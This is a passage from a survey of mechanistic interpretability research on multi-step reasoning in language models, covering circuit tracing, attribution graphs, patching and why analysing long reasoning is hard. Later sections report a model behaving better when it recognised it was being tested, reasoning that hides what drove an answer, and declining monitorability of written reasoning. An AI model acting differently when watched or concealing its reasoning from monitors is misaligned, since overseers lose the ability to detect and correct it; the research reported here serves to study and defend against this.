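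*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports how long each step took for Gemma 3 4B, which processes images and text. Training a transcoder for every layer took about 60 hours on eight H100s. Computing one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single H100. Collecting the examples needed to interpret about 1,000 features in one graph took another 20 hours of H100 time, and people still had to group the features by hand.

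This burden grows when a study needs many graphs. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed one for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote, and describes the process as computationally demanding. The researchers trained a classifier to detect faulty lines from overall properties of the graph, such as its density and how much influence came from error nodes, rather than from what individual features meant. For Python it achieved an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.51 for the model's confidence in its output. A classifier trained on Java graphs scored only 0.55 on Python, so most of what it had learned didn't carry over. In a separate case study, He and colleagues did interpret a feature, to which they traced a bug in a search function. Suppressing that feature made the model write the correct line.

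Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel and colleagues automated this step for graphs of Gemma 2 2B. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini wrote a short description of each feature, based on texts that activated it and the tokens it made more or less likely. The model then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the others to groups in batches, and merged or removed groups in a final pass. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

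On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method missed. Suppressing the intermediate groups made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. The Dallas result therefore extends to many similar questions and to another model, although every question used the same template and the researchers knew which step to look for.

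Searching without a known target was less productive. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a language model select ten for human review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma 2 2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and in a longer continuation the model named the Flathead River.

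Arithmetic was harder still. Across about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 groups had descriptions that referred to a step in the calculation. Most descriptions named digits or other symbols in the prompt. Yet in a sample of these graphs, a language model given a group's description picked out the member feature from ten candidates 87% of the time. A group can therefore be coherent and easy to describe without explaining how the model being studied gets its answer.

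## What has been found about the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude Haiku 3.5 first identifies Texas and then Austin, both within a single forward pass. Researchers have explained longer chains of reasoning most completely in tiny transformers trained on one artificial task. In pretrained language models, they have found parts of the mechanism for problems whose solutions take a few written sentences. For much longer reasoning, they can measure which sentences affect the answer, but they know little about how the network uses them. In their survey of this research, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Pan, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the field still lacks a unified theory of how language models reason.

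### Climbing a tree one level per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. The prompt lists the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, then gives a goal and the root. The model must output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. It has six layers with one attention head each and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it output the entire correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

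At each branch, the model has a single forward pass to determine which child leads to the goal. It does this by climbing up from the goal, which involves no choices because each node has only one parent, whereas searching downwards would mean trying several branches.

Take a small tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 3→6 and 6→7, where the root is 1 and the goal is 7. The model finds the first move as follows:

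1. In layer 1, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the stream at the 7 in "6→7" now also contains 6. At the last position, which holds the root, the head copies in the goal, 7.
2. In layer 2, the head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 7 and copies its start, 6.
3. In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 6 and copies 3.
4. In layer 4, the head finds the edge that ends in 3 and copies 1, the root.

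The last position now contains the whole chain from 1 to 7, and the right output is 3.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb the tree deduction heads. A deduction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token before it ([A][B] … [B] → [A]), whereas an induction head copies the token after it. Both rely on a first-layer head that moves information one token forward. An induction head uses that information in its keys to find which token to copy, while a deduction head uses it in its values as the content it copies.

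The researchers first used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, to check what information was present. Before layer 1, a probe at the end of an edge could hardly identify where the edge started (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect). After layer 1, the score was 1.00.

Since a probe can find information that the network never uses, they also applied causal scrubbing. This method replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, chosen so that the two outputs should mean the same if the hypothesis is right. Here the head in layer $\ell$ should write the node that is $\ell-1$ edges above the goal, so the researchers swapped outputs between trees that share that node. They measured

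$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}},$$

where each $L$ is a loss and the random model gives every token the same logit. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100%. Unlike a faithfulness score, this result supports the description of each head.

The limit is five edges because five layers remain after the first. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes, using the positions of tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Later layers merge the partial paths at the last position. Replacing the register tokens' activations with those from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a large effect beyond that.

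The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Their heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to raises the logit of its start node and lowers that of its end node. For most nodes with children, the two effects roughly cancel, while most leaves only have their logits lowered. The logit of a child of the current node isn't lowered, because the heads don't attend to the edge leading to it, and it is raised if that child has children.

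The explanation is less complete for long paths, where deduction heads account for the first four layers but not the last two. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although they trained the model on shuffled lists. A later theoretical paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), considers one-layer models that write out their steps. These models can write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it, using extra tokens instead of the extra layers in Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

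### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a two-layer transformer can carry out many more steps by writing down each result. Their tasks all have the form

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t),$$

in which the model combines the previous result with the next input. In the parity task, for example, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and each result says whether the number of 1s so far is even (0) or odd (1). For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the full sequence is as follows.

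| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model has just written the second result, at position 7, and has to write the third. It needs the second result and the third input. The second result is already in the stream at position 7, so the model only has to fetch the input:

1. The first-layer head attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position, 5.
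2. The first MLP layer helps turn the two positions into a query for position $7-5+1=3$.
3. The second-layer head attends to position 3 and copies the input there, which is 1.
4. The second MLP layer combines this 1 with the previous result, also 1, and the model writes 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. It uses Q-composition with positions, much like the variant of induction that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2. The model uses the same two heads at every step, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the chain. Cabannes and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 32 tokens, which need up to 32 steps.

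Researchers derived the mechanism on paper before looking for it in trained models, and the attention patterns there matched it. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the heads to attend exactly as the theory requires, and fell almost to chance when they removed either head's attention to its target.

What the heads do doesn't depend on $F$, so they should be reusable for other tasks. To test this, the researchers took a model that had learned to copy its input and retrained only its second MLP layer on parity. It reached 100% accuracy within 20 passes through the data. Pretraining on a different arithmetic task also reduced the total training needed for parity from about 1,000 passes to under 300.

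Some models learned other mechanisms. When the residual stream had few dimensions, the second head sometimes attended only to every other input and relied on the first layer to copy the neighbouring input. A one-layer model also learned to write correct parity chains, so it must have used a different circuit.

The account explains how the model retrieves the information for each step, but not how the MLP layer computes $F$. The tasks are also simpler than most reasoning because the inputs are always used in list order, so the model never has to select what to do next.

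### Steps that the model doesn't write

Some models replace written steps with vectors. One method, CODI, trains a single network to work in two modes. In the first, the network writes out every intermediate result. In the second, it produces a fixed number of vectors and then answers. Training pushes the second mode's activations just before the answer towards those from the first.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used this method to train three-layer transformers with six such vectors. They adapted one of Cabannes and colleagues' tasks:

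$$s_1=x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}.$$

With three inputs, the only intermediate result is $s_2$. Liang and Pan looked for it with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers. They could read $s_2$ from all six vectors, and its average probability was between 0.36 and 0.71.

Patching showed that $x_2$ affected the answer only through the early positions. Liang and Pan changed $x_2$ and then restored single activations from the original run. Restoring the activation at the marker before the first vector recovered every answer. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80%, and restoring the late vectors recovered none. When they changed the last input, $x_3$, instead, restoring the vectors had no effect, but restoring an activation at the answer position recovered every answer. The model therefore computes $s_2$ early and combines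 it with $x_3$ at the end.

With four inputs, the model formed both intermediate results. With longer chains of up to 32 inputs, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results, even when they allowed up to 20 vectors.

This happens because multiplying by $x$ modulo 50 leaves only $50/\gcd(x,50)$ possible values. If $x$ is 25, the next result can only be 1 or 26, and the earlier inputs affect it only by making the previous result even or odd. Only 20 of the 49 possible inputs preserve all the information from earlier steps, so a long chain almost always contains a recent input that discards much of it.

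With a prime modulus such as 41, no input discards any information. The model did much worse with such a modulus, and Liang and Pan could no longer read even the last intermediate result. A correct answer to a 31-step problem modulo 50 is therefore weak evidence that the model computed all 31 steps. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a second task, where they directly controlled how much information each step discards. They identified where the intermediate results appear and how those results reach the answer, but not how the network multiplies.

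Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, studied a task that, unlike those above, requires a model to check its own work. In this task, CountDown, a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained a model with the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which gave it a very regular way of writing out and checking its attempts. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop it from verifying its answers. The heads most responsible were previous-token heads. Lee and colleagues found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model, but they describe what they found as a necessary part of a possibly larger circuit.

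### Short chains in pretrained models

Pretrained models do some multi-step reasoning without writing out the steps. A survey by Pan and colleagues cites a study by Biran and colleagues of two-step questions like the one about Dallas. Early layers identified the intermediate entity, and later layers used it. Many wrong answers arose because the model identified the entity too late, and copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one could correct these errors. Models also often take shortcuts, answering by direct association without the intermediate step. In another study that the survey describes, removing questions that a model could answer this way reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

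Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied the chains of reasoning that Llama-2 7B writes. They used invented categories to keep knowledge of the world out of the problem. One prompt is "Tumpuses are bright. Lempuses are tumpuses. Max is a lempus", followed by a question about whether Max is bright. The model writes that Max is a lempus and lempuses are tumpuses, so Max is a tumpus, and that tumpuses are bright, so Max is bright.

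The researchers divided such responses into ten predictions: five choices of what to state next, three copies of a stated fact and two deductions. The sets of heads for the three types overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected each type to have its own circuit. The heads they had selected for the deductions worked well for all ten predictions. Keeping about 400 of the model's 1,024 heads and replacing the others with averages preserved over 90% of its accuracy.

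Dutta and colleagues found that several attention heads, all in the second half of the network, wrote the same answer in parallel. They then traced where these heads got the answer. Some routes led back to the question, some to the model's own written steps, and some to the worked examples in the prompt, where the same invented word could have a different role. The two deductions used routes from the written steps, so the model was at least partly using its own text.

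Dutta and colleagues' account is much less detailed than that of the Mary-and-John circuit. They describe the general flow of information among hundreds of heads, for a chain with only two deductions.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) extended patching to a whole written solution. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 32 short arithmetic word problems, once with written reasoning and once answering directly. For each token of the written reasoning, they copied one head's output into the direct run just after "The answer is" and measured how close the prediction came to the one after written reasoning.

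No single head changed the prediction much, so the researchers grouped the written tokens by part of speech, took the three most effective heads for each group and patched them all together. This brought the prediction substantially closer to the prediction made after written reasoning, while patching in random values did not. They then set the selected heads to zero. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32.

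| Heads set to zero | Written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected by patching | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected by their response to random values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The selected heads clearly matter, but probably not only for reasoning, because the model also lost most of its ability to complete equations such as "14 + 312 =". The third row also shows a problem with the method, because heads selected by their response to meaningless values did nearly as much damage. The procedure may therefore partly find heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. Dura and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim to have found a complete or isolated reasoning circuit.

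Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, took the whole residual stream at one token of the model's written reasoning and patched it into a run in which the model answered directly. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, of which Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% with written reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, sometimes even when the written solution had been wrong.

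That standard is easy to meet, because the researchers tried every written token at about half the layers. A solution of 100 tokens allows about 1,600 attempts in a model with 32 layers. When they replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones, 20.7% of the patches still worked. It is also unclear whether the other patches transferred a solution. Patches from verbs, names and early tokens succeeded more often than those from operands, and the model often wrote out its reasoning afterwards. Some of these patches may only have made the model start reasoning step by step.

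### Attribution graphs for individual steps

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to detect wrong steps in solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the model's MLP layers with transcoders, built a graph for each step and trained a classifier on overall properties of each graph, such as the number of active features, how strongly they influence the output and how densely they are connected. The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong steps.

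| Problems | Graphs | Best method without graphs | Graphs, trained on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The last column shows the better of the two possible transfers. The classifier therefore learns signs of error that are mostly specific to one kind of problem. It is also unreliable on the ordinary word problems in GSM8K, where catching 95% of the wrong steps would mean flagging about 80% of the right ones.

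The classifier can detect an error without showing what went wrong, but Zhao and colleagues explained one error in more detail. Given $7\times((5+9)+7)$, the model correctly computed $5+9=14$ and then wrote $7\times14=98$, multiplying too soon. Using the graph, they found an unusually active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model wrote $14+7=21$ and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These explanations cover single steps. The researchers avoided reasoning models that search and backtrack because those models' reasoning paths are harder to analyse.

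Correct reasoning can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this from a sequence of small attribution graphs, one per sentence. They consider a full graph of a long chain of thought impractical, so they trace only a few tokens in each sentence. They choose tokens where the model was uncertain and a different token would change the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions.

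A neural network then compresses each graph into a vector. Shen and colleagues connect these vectors into one graph of the whole trace, build a second graph from the model's average activations for each sentence, and use the distance between the two as the unfaithfulness score. This score outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. But the second graph, which is supposed to represent the written text, also comes from the model's activations. A large distance therefore shows a mismatch between two representations of the model's internal state, which is not enough to conclude that the text misdescribes the computation. Compressing the graphs also makes it harder to tell which mechanism caused the mismatch.

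### Which sentences matter in a long trace

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treat whole sentences as the units of long reasoning. Their main measure uses resampling. For a given sentence, they have the model continue its reasoning 100 times from that point and record the final answers. They then compare continuations that include the sentence with continuations in which the model replaced it with one that had a different meaning.

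Bogdan and colleagues found that the most important sentences in a model's reasoning, which they call thought anchors, are typically those where the model makes a plan or backtracks. A sentence is important in this sense if replacing it with one that has a different meaning greatly changes how often the model reaches the right answer. For example, 80% of continuations might end in the right answer after "Let me check this by a different method", but only 30% when the model writes a sentence with another meaning instead.

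A sentence with a low score may still contain useful information. If the model leaves out a necessary calculation but does it two sentences later, the final answer may stay the same. The measure also treats the network as a black box. It can show that a change of plan affected the answer, but not what made the model change its plan or how later computation used the new plan. It also requires a lot of computation, since a trace of 100 sentences needs about 10,000 continuations.

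Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the network. They found receiver heads, which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences instead of spreading it over the trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which uses these heads to find key sentences in reasoning by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, identifies them by the kurtosis of their attention,

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\right)^2},$$

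where $a_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives and $\bar a$ is the average. If a head gives all its attention to one of 20 sentences, the kurtosis is about 18. If it divides its attention equally between ten of them, the kurtosis is 1. A sentence's score is then the attention it receives through these heads from sentences several steps later.

The receiver-head result describes where heads attend, as the prefix-matching score does for induction heads. It doesn't identify what a receiver head copies from a sentence or why it selects that sentence. In a third method, Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence and measured the effect on the tokens of each later sentence. This gives a causal map of dependencies between sentences, not between parts of the network.

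### When a wrong step changes the answer

Changing a model's written reasoning can also show how much its answer depends on that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions of at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue, then checked whether the final answer was wrong. They ran this test on Gemma-2-9B with three benchmarks.

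| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

An altered step misled the model more often on benchmarks where it was less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend. A distilled DeepSeek-R1 model was misled less often overall, with smaller differences between benchmarks.

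Jia and Mu altered numbers on GSM8K but inserted misleading statements on the other two benchmarks, which complicates the comparison. So they also inserted misleading statements on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and altered numbers in the arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, which led to wrong answers in 64.5%. They attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to the difficulty of the task and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. But the kind of alteration seems to matter more on some tasks, since misleading statements caused errors in less than a quarter of cases on the same arithmetic problems.

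Jia and Mu describe written reasoning on easy tasks as decorative, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. A model that recovers from one wrong step can still use the correct steps before it and the new ones it writes afterwards. On GSM8K, where wrong steps had the least effect, Mehrafarin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B solved only 8.7% of problems when it had to answer directly. The written steps clearly help there, even if no single step determines the answer.

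Jia and Mu also used probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict whether the model would follow the error. The probes did much better than always guessing the most common outcome. Adding a single probe direction to the activations didn't reliably change what the model did, but using eight directions at the strongest setting changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

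## Why circuit analysis has not reached long reasoning

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by comparing nearly identical sentences, scoring one predicted word and tracing the effect backwards through twelve layers. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it answers, and at that length each of these steps either takes more computation or stops making sense. More computing power would solve some of these problems but not others.

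### How the graph grows

The Mary-and-John sentences have about 16 tokens. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which gives about 2,300 head-position pairs per sentence. Each of the circuit's 26 heads acts at one position, so the circuit uses about 1.1% of these pairs. A head at position $i$ can attend to $i$ positions, so each head has $n(n+1)/2$ possible attention links in a text of $n$ tokens.

| | 16 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
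|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, head-position pairs | 2,304 | 1.44 million |
| GPT-2 small, attention links | 19,584 | 7.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B, head-position pairs | 16,384 | 10.2 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attention links | 139,264 | 51 billion |

The right-hand figures for GPT-2 small are hypothetical because it can't read more than 1,024 tokens, but Llama 3.1 8B can read texts of the length used for those figures. If a circuit again used 1.1% of the pairs, a researcher would have to explain about 16,000 pairs in GPT-2 small and about 116,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

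Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because each graph usually explains one token. At the 20 minutes per graph that Yang and colleagues reported, 10,000 graphs would take about 139 days on one H100 processor. Labelling them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take one person five to ten years of full-time work. Patel and colleagues' automatic labelling would cost between $500 and $6,000. These estimates come from short prompts and would rise with longer ones, but a large laboratory could afford the work, so the number of graphs alone would not prevent the analysis.

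The explanation also doesn't have to grow as fast as the graph. Cabannes and colleagues' iteration head uses the same two attention heads at every step, so one description covers a chain of any length the model can handle. If long reasoning reuses a modest number of mechanisms, researchers could study each one once. But they would first have to identify which of the 10,000 tokens involve the same mechanism. Shen and colleagues add that a graph of a whole trace would be too detailed to match easily with the sentences the model wrote.

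### Comparison prompts that stop matching

Patching needs two prompts that line up token for token, but in long reasoning the text the model writes after them diverges almost immediately. For example, a problem about packing 12 lamps into boxes of 4 still lines up with the same problem about 15 lamps. But in the first run the model writes that it needs three boxes, and in the second it writes about what to do with the three lamps left over. By the hundredth written token, one text may have a number where the other has "because". Copying an activation from one run to the other at that position no longer tests the effect of a single difference.

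A researcher can instead give the model the altered prompt followed by the original reasoning. The positions then match, but the reasoning refers to 12 lamps while the altered prompt has 15, so the experiment partly measures how the model handles a contradiction. Ignoring positions, as Conmy and colleagues did in the docstring task, would lose the distinction between steps.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) extend attribution patching to distinguish positions. They line up examples of different lengths using a schema, which is a list of text spans that play the same role in every example. For the Mary-and-John task, a schema might have spans for the first name, the second name and the place. A language model can write and apply the schema. The resulting circuits balanced small size and faithfulness better than those from earlier methods.

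A schema for reasoning could divide traces into spans such as "restates the problem" or "checks a result". It would help to the extent that the traces share these spans. If one trace abandons two approaches and another succeeds at once, some spans in the first have no counterpart in the second, so more computation alone cannot solve the matching problem.

### Scoring an effect without a single answer token

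The logit difference compares one right token with one wrong token. Researchers would learn little about a long derivation from applying this metric to its final answer. Suppose the last lines are "the total is 42" and "Answer: 42". The model can produce the final 42 by copying it from the line above, so patching would find the heads that copy the number and miss those that helped work it out thousands of tokens earlier.

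Scoring all the text avoids this problem, but the score can change greatly even when the answer does not. If ablating a head lowers the log-probability of each written token by 0.001 nats on average, the probability of a 10,000-token trace falls by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model might still give the same answer, because many other wordings lead to it.

What matters is usually how an intervention changes the distribution of final answers, which researchers estimate by resampling continuations, as in *Thought Anchors*. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance by the divergence between the answers with the sentence replaced and with it kept:

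$$\text{importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{replaced}}\,\Vert\,P_{\text{kept}}\right).$$

A replacement counts as different in meaning if its cosine similarity to the original is below the median. Suppose 80% of continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 50% without it, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The sentence's importance is then $0.5\log(0.5/0.8)+0.5\log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$.

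Sampling can detect an effect this large with about a hundred continuations, but searching for a circuit means ranking many much smaller effects. Suppose ablating a head lowers accuracy from 50% to 49%. Measuring that difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 continuations with the head and 20,000 without it. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B this way would take more than 20 million continuations, each perhaps thousands of tokens long. By contrast, one forward pass in the Mary-and-John task gives the exact logit difference for a sentence. The obstacle is again mostly the amount of computation, which here could be too much even for a large laboratory.

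### Gradients stop at written tokens

Within a single forward pass, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each component without testing them one by one. It can't do this when the effect passes through text the model writes. Suppose "7" has a logit of 5.0 and "8" has 4.9, and the software always picks the token with the higher logit. Raising the logit of "8" by 0.05 changes nothing, but raising it by 0.15 makes the model write "8", which may change all the text that follows. The gradient of the chosen token with respect to the logit is zero on both sides of the switch, so it can't be used to predict the change.

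Later positions attend to the activations at earlier ones, so an early step can also affect a later one without changing which tokens are chosen in between. Gradients follow this route if the researcher holds the text fixed. An attribution graph of a finished trace can therefore show how earlier activations led to a given token, but not how an early change would have altered the text.

When the software samples tokens at random, the average outcome does vary smoothly. Let $R$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be the strength of some intervention on the network. Then

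$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[R\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\log P(\text{text})\right].$$

Reinforcement learning uses this identity to train models on their own output. A gradient through sampled text therefore exists, but estimating it takes many continuations and the estimates are noisy. Sampling makes the total effect of an intervention harder to estimate, though not impossible. The identity still doesn't show which written steps carried the effect.

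In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) list sampling, multi-turn conversations and tool use among the reasons why nearly complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, since all three make the algorithm more complicated. Tool use adds another difficulty because, when a model runs a program and reads the result, part of the computation happens outside the network, where there are no heads or features to find.

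### Steps that the model can replace

Interventions also rely on the assumption that removing something important will change the outcome. Jia and Mu found that this assumption often fails for written reasoning steps. When they altered a step in Gemma-2-9B's solutions to school mathematics problems, 94.5% of continuations reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and another 1.6% explicitly corrected it.

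It is hard to tell whether a model has ignored an error or corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations. Across all three benchmarks, the share of successful continuations that it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording of its instructions. Two people who labelled a sample of 500 agreed on 97.4% of them, and judged that too many cases had been automatically labelled as corrections. The difference matters for circuit analysis because correcting an error requires a mechanism that detects errors, while a model that ignores the step may be working from the original question.

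*Thought Branches* describes a related problem called resilience. When researchers remove a sentence, the model often writes the same idea again later, so the sentence's measured importance is too low. The paper measures resilience by how many interventions it takes to keep the idea from coming back. It also defines a stricter measure of importance, the effect on the answer when the idea appears nowhere in the trace.

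As with the backup heads in GPT-2 small, removing one step at a time can miss steps that stand in for each other. Removing steps together would reveal them, but a trace of 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs. Sampling 100 continuations for each pair would take 495,000 continuations, and testing larger groups quickly becomes impossible. Removing an idea wherever it appears avoids testing every combination, but it selects unusual traces in which the model repeatedly leaves out something it would normally include. Even with unlimited computation, the researcher would have to decide whether a step counts as important because the model used it or because the model could not have done without it.

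### Whether there is one algorithm to find

Wang and colleagues could define their task with 15 templates and a three-step procedure. Long reasoning is harder to define this way because, in one solution, a model may plan, recall a theorem, multiply two numbers, find a contradiction and start again. A researcher who keeps every component that matters for any of these steps could end up with most of the network. Even for a chain with only two deductions, Dutta and colleagues needed about 400 of 1,024 heads.

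It is also unclear what counts as a circuit. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began with a theory in which circuits compete during training, and found that its predictions change greatly with the precise definition of a circuit. The author concluded that the definition, which had seemed a detail to fill in later, is the main problem.

There may be no compact algorithm for long reasoning as a whole, and more computing power helps less with this obstacle than with the others. Narrower questions can still have compact answers. For example, Lee and colleagues could stop a small reasoning model from verifying its answers by disabling as few as three heads. The question of why a model abandoned an approach at a particular sentence is similarly narrow, and answering it doesn't require a circuit for the other 9,000 tokens.

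### Reading the reasoning instead

A model's reasoning is already written in words, so one could argue that explaining it doesn't require a circuit. Reading the words takes little effort, and Nanda and colleagues recommend trying it before more complicated methods. The words also help the model reach correct answers, since Llama 3.1 8B solves nearly ten times as many school mathematics problems with written steps as without them.

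A model's written reasoning gives the results of steps but not how the network produced them, and it can leave out what influenced the answer. Jia and Mu cite a study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. They also argue that monitoring written reasoning is uninformative on easy tasks, where the answer hardly depends on the text, and too late on hard tasks, where the model follows wrong steps before a monitor can intervene. The argument about hard tasks is weaker, because a monitor that reads the finished reasoning can still catch an error before anyone acts on the answer.

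Newer models have made the objection less convincing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader is less able to catch problems by reading it. If these trends continue, people who read only the text will miss more of the computation.

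This could make some reasoning easier to study with circuits. When a model answers the Dallas question in one forward pass, researchers can use matched prompts and a single answer token, as they did with Mary and John. But a model can also spread unwritten reasoning over many positions while the text is about something else. The size of the graph is then still a problem, and the text no longer shows researchers where to look. Anthropic has described a kind of mental workspace in Claude whose contents don't appear in the output.

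### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on 1 December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Nanda and colleagues write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They say most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. They blame sampling, superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of methods that break activations into features.

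Their alternative, which they call pragmatic interpretability, measures progress by proxy tasks, objective tests on today's models that stand in for a later safety goal. In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in certain tests because it recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

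In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) says that attempts at near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. In the team's experience, sparse autoencoders help when researchers don't know what to look for, but simpler methods work better when they already have a concept in mind. The Sonnet case supports that distinction. It shows that partial understanding can be enough to suppress a known tendency, which is a different goal from explaining how a model reached a conclusion.

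Anthropic's team changed its priorities over the following year. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that monitorability is declining, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent. Another is that the team needs to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and systems, where it matters a lot what the model was representing when it acted.

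Anthropic's reasons for its change concern how soon safety work needs results, and would apply even if circuit analysis were going well. Google DeepMind's team also gives a qualified judgement of the research itself. Nanda and colleagues can't rule out that full reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, and call it one bet among several.

### The case for continuing

Some critics object more to how research is chosen than to any particular project. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries rarely come from research planned around a use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Historical examples can't settle this disagreement because they include only the open-ended searches that succeeded.

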